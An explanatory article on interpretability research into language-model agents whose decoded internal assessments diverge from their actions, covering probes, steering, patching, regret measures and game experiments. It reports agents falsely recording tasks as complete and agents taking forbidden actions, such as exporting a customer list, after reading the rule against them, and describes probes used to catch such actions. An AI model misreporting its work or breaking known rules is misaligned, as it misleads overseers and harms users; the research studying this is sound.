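# When a language-model agent's internal assessment and its actions come apart

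## How researchers read what an agent's model encodes

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps. At each step, it reads an observation, issues an action such as a tool call or a command, and reads the result. Agents sometimes report success when nothing has changed. Suppose the task is to turn on a phone's Wi-Fi. The agent taps the Wi-Fi switch, but the tap does nothing, and the next screen still shows the switch as off. In its note on the step, the agent still records the task as complete, and then it stops.

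Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built this case as a test in *Claim Laundering*, but similar cases occur in working software. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) lists a web-automation program that reported a file-saving task as done without writing the file. Researchers call such a report a false success.

Four things can disagree in the Wi-Fi case:

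- the true state of the environment (the Wi-Fi is off);
- what the model's hidden states encode, meaning the facts that someone can recover from the numbers the model computes on its way to an output (a small classifier run on those numbers gave a probability near zero that the tap had worked);
- what the agent writes (the task is complete);
- what the agent does (it stops, where a second tap was the obvious move).

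In the Wi-Fi case, the classifier recovers the failed tap from the model's hidden states, but the agent's note and action both assume the Wi-Fi is on. If the hidden states had also encoded "Wi-Fi on", this would be an ordinary error of perception, in which the agent misread the screen and acted sensibly on the misreading. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures one version of this mismatch as the value an agent loses by taking its chosen action instead of the best action under its decoded belief. Whether any such mismatch counts as knowledge the agent failed to use depends heavily on how researchers read hidden states and what they check afterwards.

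### The agent loop and the hidden states

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness builds the prompt, passes it to the model, carries out the action in the model's output and starts again with the result. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle in more detail. The agent adds each observation to a running history, and the model produces an action from that history, often after some written reasoning. The action changes the environment, which yields a new observation. Ideally, the agent also compares the outcome with its prediction and replans if they differ.

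In the usual design, only the text in that history carries over from one step to the next, so the model's own notes come back to it as input. After the failed tap, the prompt contains both the note recording success and the screen text listing the switch as off, and the model has to produce an action from this conflicting information.

Inside the model, each token (a word or a piece of one) starts out as a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms the result at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that was already there:

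state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Each layer adds to a running sum called the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes as a channel that all the components share. A fact that an early layer adds to the stream can therefore still be there at the end even if no later layer used it. The next token, and so the action, depends on what reaches the final layer in a form that the model's output step can use.

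To read a model's hidden states, a researcher has to pick a layer and a token. The choice of token matters because it determines what the model has read and written by then. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) takes one reading just after the agent receives the deciding fact, another after the agent finishes a turn's reasoning but before it writes the tool call, and a third just before the final report. A signal in the second reading can come from the plan the agent wrote in that turn, but a signal in the first cannot, because the agent had not yet written the plan.

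### Training a probe

Most of this research relies on probes, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a simple classifier, the probe, on the output of each layer of an image-recognition network without changing the network itself. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once.

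To build a probe for the question "did the last step work?", a researcher runs the agent many times, saves the hidden state at the chosen layer and token, and labels each saved state 1 if the step took effect and 0 if it did not. The environment usually supplies the labels. The probe is then a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the step worked. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct label y. A penalty on large weights discourages overfitting. For a toy hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, −1), with weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the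 total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82.

The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. Some researchers find the direction without regression, by subtracting the average hidden state of one class from the average of the other.

When a linear probe succeeds, it shows that the model has put a fact into a form that one weighted sum can read. A sufficiently powerful classifier wouldn't show this, because it could extract the fact from almost any layer as long as the fact was in the input, as the word "Off" is in the Wi-Fi prompt. Alain and Bengio used linear probes to study how ResNet-50, an image classifier, arranges information. No layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it, yet the probes' error fell steadily with depth, from 94% near the input to 31% at the last block they measured.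 The deeper layers had made the classes easier for a linear probe to separate without adding information.

### Scoring it

Probes are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, suppose three steps that worked have probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three that failed have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The step that worked scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

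| | Failed, 0.6 | Failed, 0.3 | Failed, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked, 0.9 | right order | right order | right order |
| Worked, 0.7 | right order | right order | right order |
| Worked, 0.4 | wrong order | right order | right order |

Eight pairs out of nine are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by ten leaves it at 0.89, but a rule such as "raise an alarm below 0.5" then fires on every step. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show where to set the threshold or how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

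Pooling different tasks can also inflate a probe's score. If most failures come from one kind of task, a probe that detects only the kind of task will still put most pairs in the right order. Fayyazi and colleagues avoid this by comparing cases only within the same model and task template, then averaging over the groups.

### Controls that keep a probe honest

Testing a probe on held-out tasks rules out memorisation of particular screens or runs. Splitting individual steps at random is not enough, because two steps from the same run share most of their text, and a probe can identify the run and reproduce its label. Aghzal and colleagues therefore assign whole episodes to the training set or the test set. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues go further and hold out entire apps, tasks or shopping goals. Even these splits do not reveal when a probe relies on a cue that every task shares. If a simulator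 prints "Nothing happens." after each failed command, a probe that detects the phrase will do just as well on new tasks.

Random labels address a different concern, that the probe has learned the task by itself and relies little on information in the hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing about language links words to these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A slightly larger probe, with one hidden layer of its own, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5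 for the larger one. The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have memorised nearly all of it, which is much of the reason for preferring linear probes.

A common variant shuffles the true labels among the examples, repeats the whole fit and tests on held-out data, where the score should drop to chance. If it stays high, either something has leaked from the training set or the probe is using some property that survived the shuffle, and which properties survive depends on how the labels are shuffled. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which uses synthetic sequence tasks, the control swaps whole sequences of labels between examples, which preserves any pattern tied to position. On the task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502 in accuracy, against at least 0.9997 for the real ones. In *Chain-of-Thought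 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), one control shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position in the model's reasoning, so a probe that beats it must be using more than how far along the text a state lies. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat this control by 0.284 AUROC on average. Probes of agents need the same care, because a probe can score well on position alone if late steps fail more often than early ones.

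To test whether reading the hidden states adds anything, researchers can compare the probe with a classifier that receives only the input text. Fayyazi and colleagues give their classifier everything the agent has read and written up to the same moment, as TF-IDF scores, which are word counts that give more weight to rarer words. If this classifier matches the probe, the fact was evident from the text, and the probe's score is no evidence that the model worked anything out. The agent may still have ignored the fact, which is a separate failure. If the probe does better, the text classifier may just have been weak, since word counts can easily miss a failure that a long screen description only implies. Another language model reading the same text is a stronger baseline, and Fayyazi and colleagues use those as well.

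Barez and colleagues also recommend a comparison with probes on random representations, because a probe can perform well even when the network is untrained. In Alain and Bengio's experiments with handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network with random weights were enough to cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe that passes all of these controls shows that a fact can be decoded from the model, but not that the model uses it. Researchers knew this well before 2025. Alain and Bengio described their probes as a way to test whether a layer contains information, and Hewitt and Liang showed how much of a good score can come from the probe itself. Barez and colleagues credit Hewitt and Liang, and a 2022 review of probing by Yonatan Belinkov, with the blunter warning that high probe accuracy does not imply causal relevance.

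Evidence of causal use has to come from changing a hidden state and watching whether the action changes in the expected way. Steering does this by adding a vector during the run:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is often the probe's own direction or the difference between two class averages, and α sets the strength. For the Wi-Fi agent, a researcher would add the direction for "the step failed" and see whether the agent taps again. In a well-known example outside agents, researchers find a direction for refusal by subtracting the average hidden state on requests a model complies with from the average on requests it refuses. Barez and colleagues recount that shifting the hidden state along this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses.

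Any large enough change to a model's activations will disturb its output, so Fayyazi and colleagues require their steering vectors to outperform a random vector of the same size. Even then, steering can work for the wrong reason, because the vector may shift several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not use on its own.

One can also take the fact away, by deleting the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction:

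h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If deleting a direction from the model's activations changes its behaviour, the model was probably using information in that direction, though the deletion may have damaged other information too. Unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since it may hold the same fact in a second direction or process it by another path. *Refit the Probe* states this limit in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

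Activation patching uses real hidden states in place of an artificial push. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the Louvre prompt and save the hidden states.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
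4. Repeat for other layers and positions, to find where the landmark influences the answer.

For the Wi-Fi agent, the two prompts would differ only in the state of the switch. Researchers often report the share of the difference that the patch restores. For example, the log-probability of stopping might be −0.4 when the screen lists the switch as on and −1.4 when it lists the switch as off. If copying one hidden state from the first run into the second raises the log-probability from −1.4 to −0.9, the patch restores half of the difference.

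Copying a hidden state from a run with the correct behaviour into a run without it tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If the behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one won't bring it back, and a researcher who tries only that test will miss both. If either component is enough on its own, the behaviour survives when one is broken. This happens in language models: when researchers disable certain components, backups partly take over, and in one study they compensated for about 70% of the loss.

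These methods are harder to apply to agents. Patching needs two runs that differ in one respect, but Aghzal and colleagues point out that after a single different action, the two runs soon have different pages and histories, with nothing comparable to copy between them. Researchers therefore construct pairs that can be compared. Fayyazi and colleagues run each task in two versions that differ in one fact, which determines whether an action is authorised. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues hold the goal and surrounding context fixed and vary only the screen or the agent's record. They caution that failures constructed this way can't be used to estimate how often actions fail silently in ordinary use.

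## What counts as a gap between assessment and action

An action conflicts with an internal assessment only if another action would have fit the assessment better. Which action would fit better depends on what the model was assessing and what the agent is trying to achieve, and researchers specify these in different ways.

### The world, the task and permission

Some experiments decode facts about the world, such as where the agent is or what card an opponent holds. Okcu and colleagues put a model in a 9 × 9 text maze, where it has to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. The maze has 142 possible states, each defined by the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The model sees the whole maze at every step. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses games in which the model has to infer something it can't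 see, such as an opponent's strategy or private card. In both settings, there is a gap if the hidden states encode the situation well enough to pick a good move but the agent makes a worse one. Okcu and colleagues describe three moves that appear to show this gap in the model's outputs. The agent walked into a wall, although the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately about the same maze.

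Other experiments decode whether the last step worked or whether the whole task is finished. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues count a step as having taken effect if the environment reached the intended state. They distinguish this from a log entry recording the attempt and from a claim that the action succeeded, either of which may appear in the agent's record. A log entry for a failed tap is true, and it misleads only if the model treats the attempt as evidence of success. There is a gap if the hidden states encode the failure but the agent still stops, buys the product or moves on to the next part of the task.

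Behaviour alone rarely reveals a gap between assessment and action. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studies embodied agents, which navigate an environment and interact with it. Some of them reported success after making no progress. The model may have misjudged the state of the task, or it may have used the report as a default way to exit, regardless of the evidence. Only in the second case could the report contradict the model's own assessment, and the experiment could not distinguish the two. The model InternVL3.5-38B showed the opposite failure. It met the goal condition in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it did not close the task with a report and mostly kept moving around. This behaviour does not show whether its hidden states encoded that the task was done.

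Experiments on rule-breaking use probes to decode from an agent's hidden states whether an action is allowed, or whether the agent is about to take it. Fayyazi and colleagues call a violation "informed" if, before acting, the agent had read the fact that determines whether the action is allowed. An agent that exports a customer list before reading the policy against it has made an ordinary mistake. Reading the policy doesn't guarantee that the hidden states encode it, though, so an informed violation counts as a gap only if a probe can also detect from them that the action is forbidden.

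Intent works differently from permission. If the hidden states encode that the agent is about to export the list and it then does so, assessment and action agree. Any conflict is with the policy or with what the agent writes about its plans. The probe that Fayyazi and colleagues use to block actions combines permission and intent. They train it to separate violations from the agent's other actions and from the same action in the version of the task that allows it. Ideally, it gives a high score only when the agent is about to take the action without permission.

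### Mistakes that are not gaps

When an agent assesses its situation wrongly and acts in line with that assessment, it makes an error of perception. The Wi-Fi case would have been an error of this kind if the hidden states had encoded "Wi-Fi on". Making such an agent follow its internal assessment more closely would not help. For example, if the maze agent's hidden states place it one cell to the left of its actual position, following them more closely would make it walk into the wall more often.

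A correct assessment can also lead to a strange action without any gap between them if the agent has an unusual goal. Suppose a poker agent folds even though its hidden states encode that the opposing card is weak. Folding is a mistake if the agent's goal is to win, but it is sensible if its instructions are to let a beginner win. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the same point about honesty. True beliefs help a model whether it aims to tell the truth or to deceive, but it will behave quite differently in each case.

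To find a gap, a researcher therefore has to specify a goal as well as decode a belief. Sobotka and colleagues state each payoff in the prompt and tell the model that all players want to maximise their points. Fayyazi and colleagues judge actions by each scenario's permission rule, which may not be the agent's own standard. An agent that encodes "not allowed" and goes ahead may be acting consistently on values that put finishing the job above following the rule. That would still be a serious failure, but making the agent's actions follow its assessments more closely would not fix it.

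### Measuring the loss

Okcu and colleagues turn the gap into a number. Let V(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s. In their maze, each action leads to exactly one next state, so V(s, a) is simply the value of that next state. The regret of an action in a known state is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best one:

regret(s, a) = [max over a′ of V(s, a′)] − V(s, a)

The agent may be unsure which state it is in, so they average the regret over the belief q(s), the probability that the probes assign to each state:

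Δ = Σ q(s) × regret(s, a)

This expected regret compares the agent with someone who can see the true state and choose the best action for it. That is too strict a standard for an agent that is really uncertain. Okcu and colleagues therefore split Δ into two parts, using the best single action under the belief as the dividing line:

R = [max over a′ of Σ q(s) V(s, a′)] − Σ q(s) V(s, a)

I = Σ q(s) [max over a′ of V(s, a′)] − [max over a′ of Σ q(s) V(s, a′)]

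R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses compared with the best action under its decoded belief. I is the expected value of perfect information, how much the agent could gain on average by learning the true state before choosing. Adding R and I cancels the term they share, so Δ = R + I.

For example, suppose the probes give a probability of 0.7 to state A and 0.3 to state B. Choosing "left" gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and choosing "right" gives the reverse.

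| | State A (0.7) | State B (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Best action for each state | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The agent goes right. Its regret is 1 if the state is A and 0 if it is B, so Δ = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Going left was the best action under the agent's belief, so R = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Knowing the state would have raised the best achievable expected value from 0.7 to 1, so I = 0.3.

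If the agent had gone left, R would have been zero and I would still have been 0.3, because I doesn't depend on the action taken. Neither number depends on the outcome. If the true state is B, going left earns nothing but involves no gap, while going right earns the full payoff with a gap of 0.4. An agent can therefore succeed often despite large gaps, or fail often without any.

R also depends on how much probability the probes assign to each state. If the agent goes right again but the probes give state A a probability of 0.9, R is 0.8 and I is 0.1. If that probability is 0.55, R falls to 0.1 and I rises to 0.45. So when R falls between two moments, the agent can appear to act more consistently just because its decoded belief has become less certain. Okcu and colleagues also report the entropy of the belief, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of the rewards.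 If going left gave a reward of 1 in both states, the entropy would be the same, but I would be zero because knowing the state would not change the choice.

In the maze, the belief comes from three probes, one each for position, key and door. Okcu and colleagues multiply the probes' probabilities, discard impossible combinations and rescale the rest to sum to 1. The key and door probes are linear, but the position probe is a small neural network, so Hewitt and Liang's warning about more powerful probes applies to it. R is calculated as if the combined belief were accurate, so an error in any of the probes will affect it.

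### Random moves and exploration

An agent that samples its actions will sometimes take one that it rates as inferior. Okcu and colleagues run their agent at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens but still allows less likely ones. If the model prefers left to right by 0.8 to 0.2, the probabilities at this temperature become about 0.88 and 0.12. The agent then goes right about one time in eight, and in the example above each of those moves has an R of 0.4, even though the model correctly preferred left. A single large R is therefore weak evidence of a gap between assessment and action. The average over many repetitions is a more sensible measure, and here it is 0.05.

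Sobotka and colleagues deal with this by calculating the expected payoff of the model's full set of action probabilities. They then repeat the comparison with the model's single most likely action, which removes the effect of sampling. The models still earn less than the best response to their decoded beliefs would, so sampling can't explain the gap in these games.

Exploration is harder to handle, because the agent gives up some immediate reward on purpose. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) study a game in which the model repeatedly presses one of several coloured buttons and tries to maximise its total reward. In their sample prompt, red has paid 0.5, green 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1 and orange −0.5, and yellow is untried. A greedy agent presses red again. A standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each button's average reward, with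 larger bonuses for buttons with fewer presses. It also tries every button at least once, so it presses yellow.

If V counts only the next reward, the measured loss is zero for pressing red and positive for pressing yellow whenever the agent expects less than 0.5 from yellow. An agent that explores well would then count as having a gap, while an agent that is stuck would not. V therefore has to include the value of what the agent will learn.

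Schmied and colleagues avoid the problem by telling the model which method to follow. They asked Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each button and act on the result. The model identified the correct button in its written calculation 87% of the time, but in those cases it still chose the greedy button 58% of the time and the optimal one only 21%. They call this a "knowing-doing gap", but they judged what the model knew from its written reasoning and did not read its activations. The mismatch they found is therefore between text and action, and it could exist whatever the hidden states encode.

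There is little exploration in Okcu and colleagues' maze, because the model can see everything. Exploration may matter more in the matrix games of Sobotka and colleagues, where two players choose between actions A and B over many rounds. Their sample prompt includes a warning that players may adapt their strategies as they play, although the opponent follows a fixed one. A model that acted on the warning might accept a lower payoff in one round to influence later ones, and a comparison of payoffs in that round alone would count this as a loss.

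### Inferring the agent's values from its choices

The maze has no stated payoffs, so Okcu and colleagues have to get V from somewhere. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would explain them. Their model assumes that the agent usually prefers better moves but sometimes errs at random:

p(a | s) = exp(V(s, a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(V(s, a′))

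They then look for the values that make the agent's actual choices most probable. This is circular, because they judge the agent's choices by values they inferred from those same choices.

Suppose an agent goes right 70% of the time out of habit, whatever the situation. Fitting the formula to this behavior makes V(right) exceed V(left) by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in every state. Going right then shows no gap, while going left, the better move under the stated payoffs in the earlier example, shows a gap of 0.85. The fitted values represent the habit as a preference, so a gap appears only when the agent departs from it.

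Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty is general. They consider machines that learn what people want by watching them. Any pattern of behaviour exactly fits a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. On this reading, the person is perfectly rational. The behaviour fits equally well if the reward penalises everything the person does and the planner always picks the worst option. Observing more behaviour can't rule these readings out, and neither can a preference for simple explanations, because the degenerate readings are among the simplest. To separate goals from bad planning, a researcher needs an outside assumption. Assuming that errors are random does not help with repeated mistakes,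 which Armstrong and Mindermann say "throw off the inference".

Language models do make repeated mistakes of this sort. Sobotka and colleagues found that models often gave the action labelled A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but gave the action labelled B much less when B was the best response. Permuting the labels showed that the extra probability followed the letter A, not the option listed first. Because the payoffs are in the prompt, this bias appears as lost points. If the values were inferred instead, it would look like a preference for whatever A stood for.

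Okcu and colleagues' method is less flexible than Armstrong and Mindermann's worst case. It assigns values to states of the maze, not to moves, and calculates each value as a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state. It can't interpret every possible habit as a preference, but an agent that drifted to the right would still seem to prefer cells on the right. The limited flexibility also makes the fitted values poor predictors of the agent's moves. On states outside the training set, they predicted 45.2% of its moves after reasoning and 29.2% before, with four moves to choose from. A large R before reasoning could therefore mean that the agent ignored its belief, or that the fitted values don't capture its goal well.

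Okcu and colleagues ran a control that avoids the circularity. In a separate four-room maze, they kept the activations and the training procedure the same but replaced the agent's own moves with those of a shortest-path planner. Accuracy on test data rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations support a nearly perfect ranking of moves, which the agent's behaviour follows only loosely. This is cleaner evidence than R that the agent had usable information it did not act on, assuming its goal was to take the shortest path, which seems reasonable in a maze with a stated goal.

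### Whether decoded information is a belief

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate information about a hidden variable that a linear probe can recover when the model selects its action. They borrow the word from game theory, where a belief is a probability distribution over things a player can't observe. The game supplies the true values, so they can use accuracy as their main criterion. Their definition doesn't assume that the model uses the information, because they want to test whether it does. They say they don't mean belief in the sense of philosophy of mind, and Okcu and colleagues similarly call their own terms "operational descriptions".

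Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded answers are mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the answers are logically consistent and survive rewording. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that some probes for the truth of a sentence fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences with "not".
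- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model tends to rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to output.

Under the last criterion, a representation that the model never uses isn't a belief, so the model's actions can't contradict it. A belief-action gap in this stricter sense can only be a lapse. To demonstrate one, a researcher would have to show that the representation guides the model's actions in most cases, and then find cases where it doesn't.

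Sobotka and colleagues reply that coherence, uniformity and use are substitutes for ground truth, which games provide. This is a fair answer for coherence and uniformity, but it works less well for use. Herrmann and Levinstein defend the use criterion on the different ground that beliefs guide action in both everyday psychology and decision theory. Knowing the opponent's true strategy doesn't show that a decoded estimate of it guides the model's actions.

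The dispute affects how to interpret a failed intervention. When Sobotka and colleagues steered hidden states along a probe's direction, the models' actions changed only weakly. They consider the objection that the probe may have captured only part of a richer representation that governs the action. In that case, the weak response would mean that the probe is a poor approximation, and the model's actions might still follow from an assessment that nobody has decoded.

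The first of their two answers is that the two readings largely coincide. Every component that reads the residual stream starts by applying a linear map to it, so whatever a linear probe can recover is readily available to the rest of the model. The model then only has to compare the expected payoffs of two actions, using a table printed in the prompt. If the representation that governs the action omits an accurate estimate that the model could easily use, the model has still failed to turn information into a good action. On this view, the objection proposes a mechanism for the gap but doesn't show that the gap is absent.

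Their other answer is that the main comparison needs no claim about which representation governs. They take the decoded belief b about the opponent's next move a′, calculate the action with the highest expected payoff,

best response = the action a that maximises Σ b(a′) × u(a, a′),

where u is the payoff, and compare its payoff with what the model earns. Nobody edits the hidden states. If the best response earns more, then information recoverable at the moment of choice would have supported better play, whatever the model was doing internally. The same holds when they use the belief that the model states in words, which involves no probe.

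This second answer shows that the models play worse than they could, but it is weaker evidence about their beliefs than it may seem. The hidden variable in this comparison is the opponent's fixed strategy, which is close to the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose each action. Sobotka and colleagues found that a linear predictor working directly from the game information in the prompt did nearly as well as the probe on this variable, though not on harder ones. A best response to a simple count of past moves might therefore beat the model by nearly as much, without reading its activations.

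In many of these games, the best action doesn't depend on what the opponent does. In the sample prompt, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points depending on the opponent's choice, and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the model believes about the opponent. If the payoffs are independent random draws, one action will dominate the other like this in half of all games. A model that picks the worse action in such a game has ignored the payoff table, and its belief about the opponent is irrelevant. A test of whether models fail to use their beliefs would have to include only games in which the belief changes which action is best.

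## Accurate beliefs and poor moves in games

A gap between assessment and action is much easier to measure in games than in tasks such as booking flights or editing code. The experimenter sets the hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or a face-down card, and can check a decoded belief against them. The rules fix the payoffs, so for any belief the experimenter can also calculate the best reply and how many points the model loses by choosing something else.

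### When a belief should change the move

In the sample prompt that Sobotka and colleagues use for their matrix games, the model earns these points:

| Model's action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| B | 9.6 | 7.9 |

As noted earlier, B pays more in both columns, so no belief about the opponent excuses playing A.

Now lower B's payoff against B from 7.9 to 2. If p is the probability that the opponent plays A, then B is the better choice when

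9.6p + 2(1 − p) > 4.2p + 4.4(1 − p)

This simplifies to 7.8p > 2.4, or p above about 0.31. Suppose the opponent has played A in two of eight rounds, which suggests a p of about 0.25. Action A then earns 4.35 points on average and B earns 3.90. If the opponent has played A in four of the eight rounds, A earns 4.30 and B earns 5.80. If a probe decodes p = 0.5 and the model still plays A, its expected score under that belief is 1.5 points lower than if it had played B.

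### Three models and three games

Sobotka and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. They prompted the models to give only the move, so the models couldn't work anything out in writing first. They applied the probes to an intermediate layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produced its move.

In the matrix games, the opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from up to 30 past rounds. In Generalized Kuhn Poker, three players each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card among the remaining players wins. In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to hide that it doesn't know. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

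Sobotka and colleagues used probes to decode five hidden variables across these games and also asked the models to state each one. The variables were the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), an opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity. The probes came closer to the truth than the models' statements on every variable except the secret word. Some of the statements were barely better than always guessing the most common value.

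The exception probably comes from the method. The secret words have no natural order, and Sobotka and colleagues judged that predicting them directly would take a much more powerful probe. So they compared the hidden states with the model's own embeddings of the candidate words, which involves no training on the task.

Training also gives the other probes an advantage. The probe for the opponent's strategy learned from about 2,600 labelled games, while the model had to answer a single question without examples. The poker probe was trained on about 1,300 hands, enough to learn something about how these particular players bet with high and low cards. The model has no such record when it plays, so some of the probes' accuracy may come from their training rather than from the model.

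The evidence is better for the matrix games. There, the linear predictor that used only the game information in the prompt predicted the equilibrium and the opponent's type no better than chance, while the probe of Llama's hidden states did well above chance. The model must have inferred some of this itself.

A stated belief may also differ from the one that guides the move. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five games with hidden information, and asked the models for their beliefs in a separate call. Where a model's action varied with the state of the game, the action's agreement with the stated belief ranged from 0.04 below chance to 0.19 above it. The two calls described the opponent differently, so Kingston and colleagues treat this as a behavioural inconsistency and make no claim about internal beliefs.

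### Harder inferences and longer games

Sobotka and colleagues then told the model that its opponent was one of two types, and tested whether it could work out which. They used three versions of the task:

- **One step:** The prompt states each type's strategy. In the sample, one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, so the model only has to count past moves and compare.
- **Two steps:** Each type has one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds, so the model has to keep separate counts.
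- **Three steps:** The prompt gives each type's payoffs without its strategy. The model has to work out how often a player with those payoffs would play A in equilibrium. In the sample, the answers are about 51% and 70%.

Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time in the one-step version. Accuracy fell below 65% with two steps, then levelled off or fell further, sometimes almost to chance. The accuracy of a probe with two hidden layers declined in the same way, so the drop isn't just a limit of linear probes.

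Some of the decline may come from limited evidence. Over eight rounds, players who choose A 51% and 70% of the time average 4.1 and 5.6 A moves, a difference that luck can easily hide. But this doesn't explain the drop from one step to two. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before stating their answers, did better with two steps than with one.

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the test with payoffs in all three prompts and counted how often each model chose the best reply to the opponent's true type. This rate fell from the one-step prompt to the two-step prompt, then rose in the three-step prompt to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3, even though the opponent's type was least decodable there. The researchers suggest that the models may choose an action directly from past moves and payoffs, without first identifying the type. The lists of strategies in the other prompts may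 also mislead the models.

The high scores may instead depend on how the scoring treats ties, which would make them weak evidence of good play. In an equilibrium of this kind, each player mixes its moves so that the other gains nothing by favouring one action. In the sample three-step prompt, if an opponent of the first type plays A 51% of the time, the model gets about 6.4 points from either action. If the opponents play their equilibrium strategies, as the set-up implies, both moves tie as best replies in such games.

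Beliefs also became less accurate in another sense as the games went on. Bayes' rule determines how far each new move should shift a belief. In the one-step sample, a move of A is 0.63/0.28 = 2.25 times as likely from the second type as from the first, so it should multiply the odds of the second type by 2.25. One A should therefore raise the probability of the second type from 50% to 69%, and another A should raise it to 84%.

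Sobotka and colleagues compared these ideal shifts with the shifts in the decoded belief, measuring both in log odds. The correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. For Llama in the matrix games, the early shifts were about the right size, but the later ones were too small. One possible explanation is that the model tracked only the opponent's share of A moves, which changes less with each new move as the rounds add up.

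Llama's hidden states also represent past rounds unevenly. In round 15, probes learned to decode the opponent's first and most recent moves fastest and the middle moves slowest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent might be able to exploit this by behaving well early and late and cheating in between, but how easily a probe decodes a past move doesn't show how much that move influences Llama's next action.

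### From belief to move

The main evidence for a gap between beliefs and moves is the payoff comparison described earlier, which covered 1,000 matrix games for each model. The best reply to the decoded belief earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

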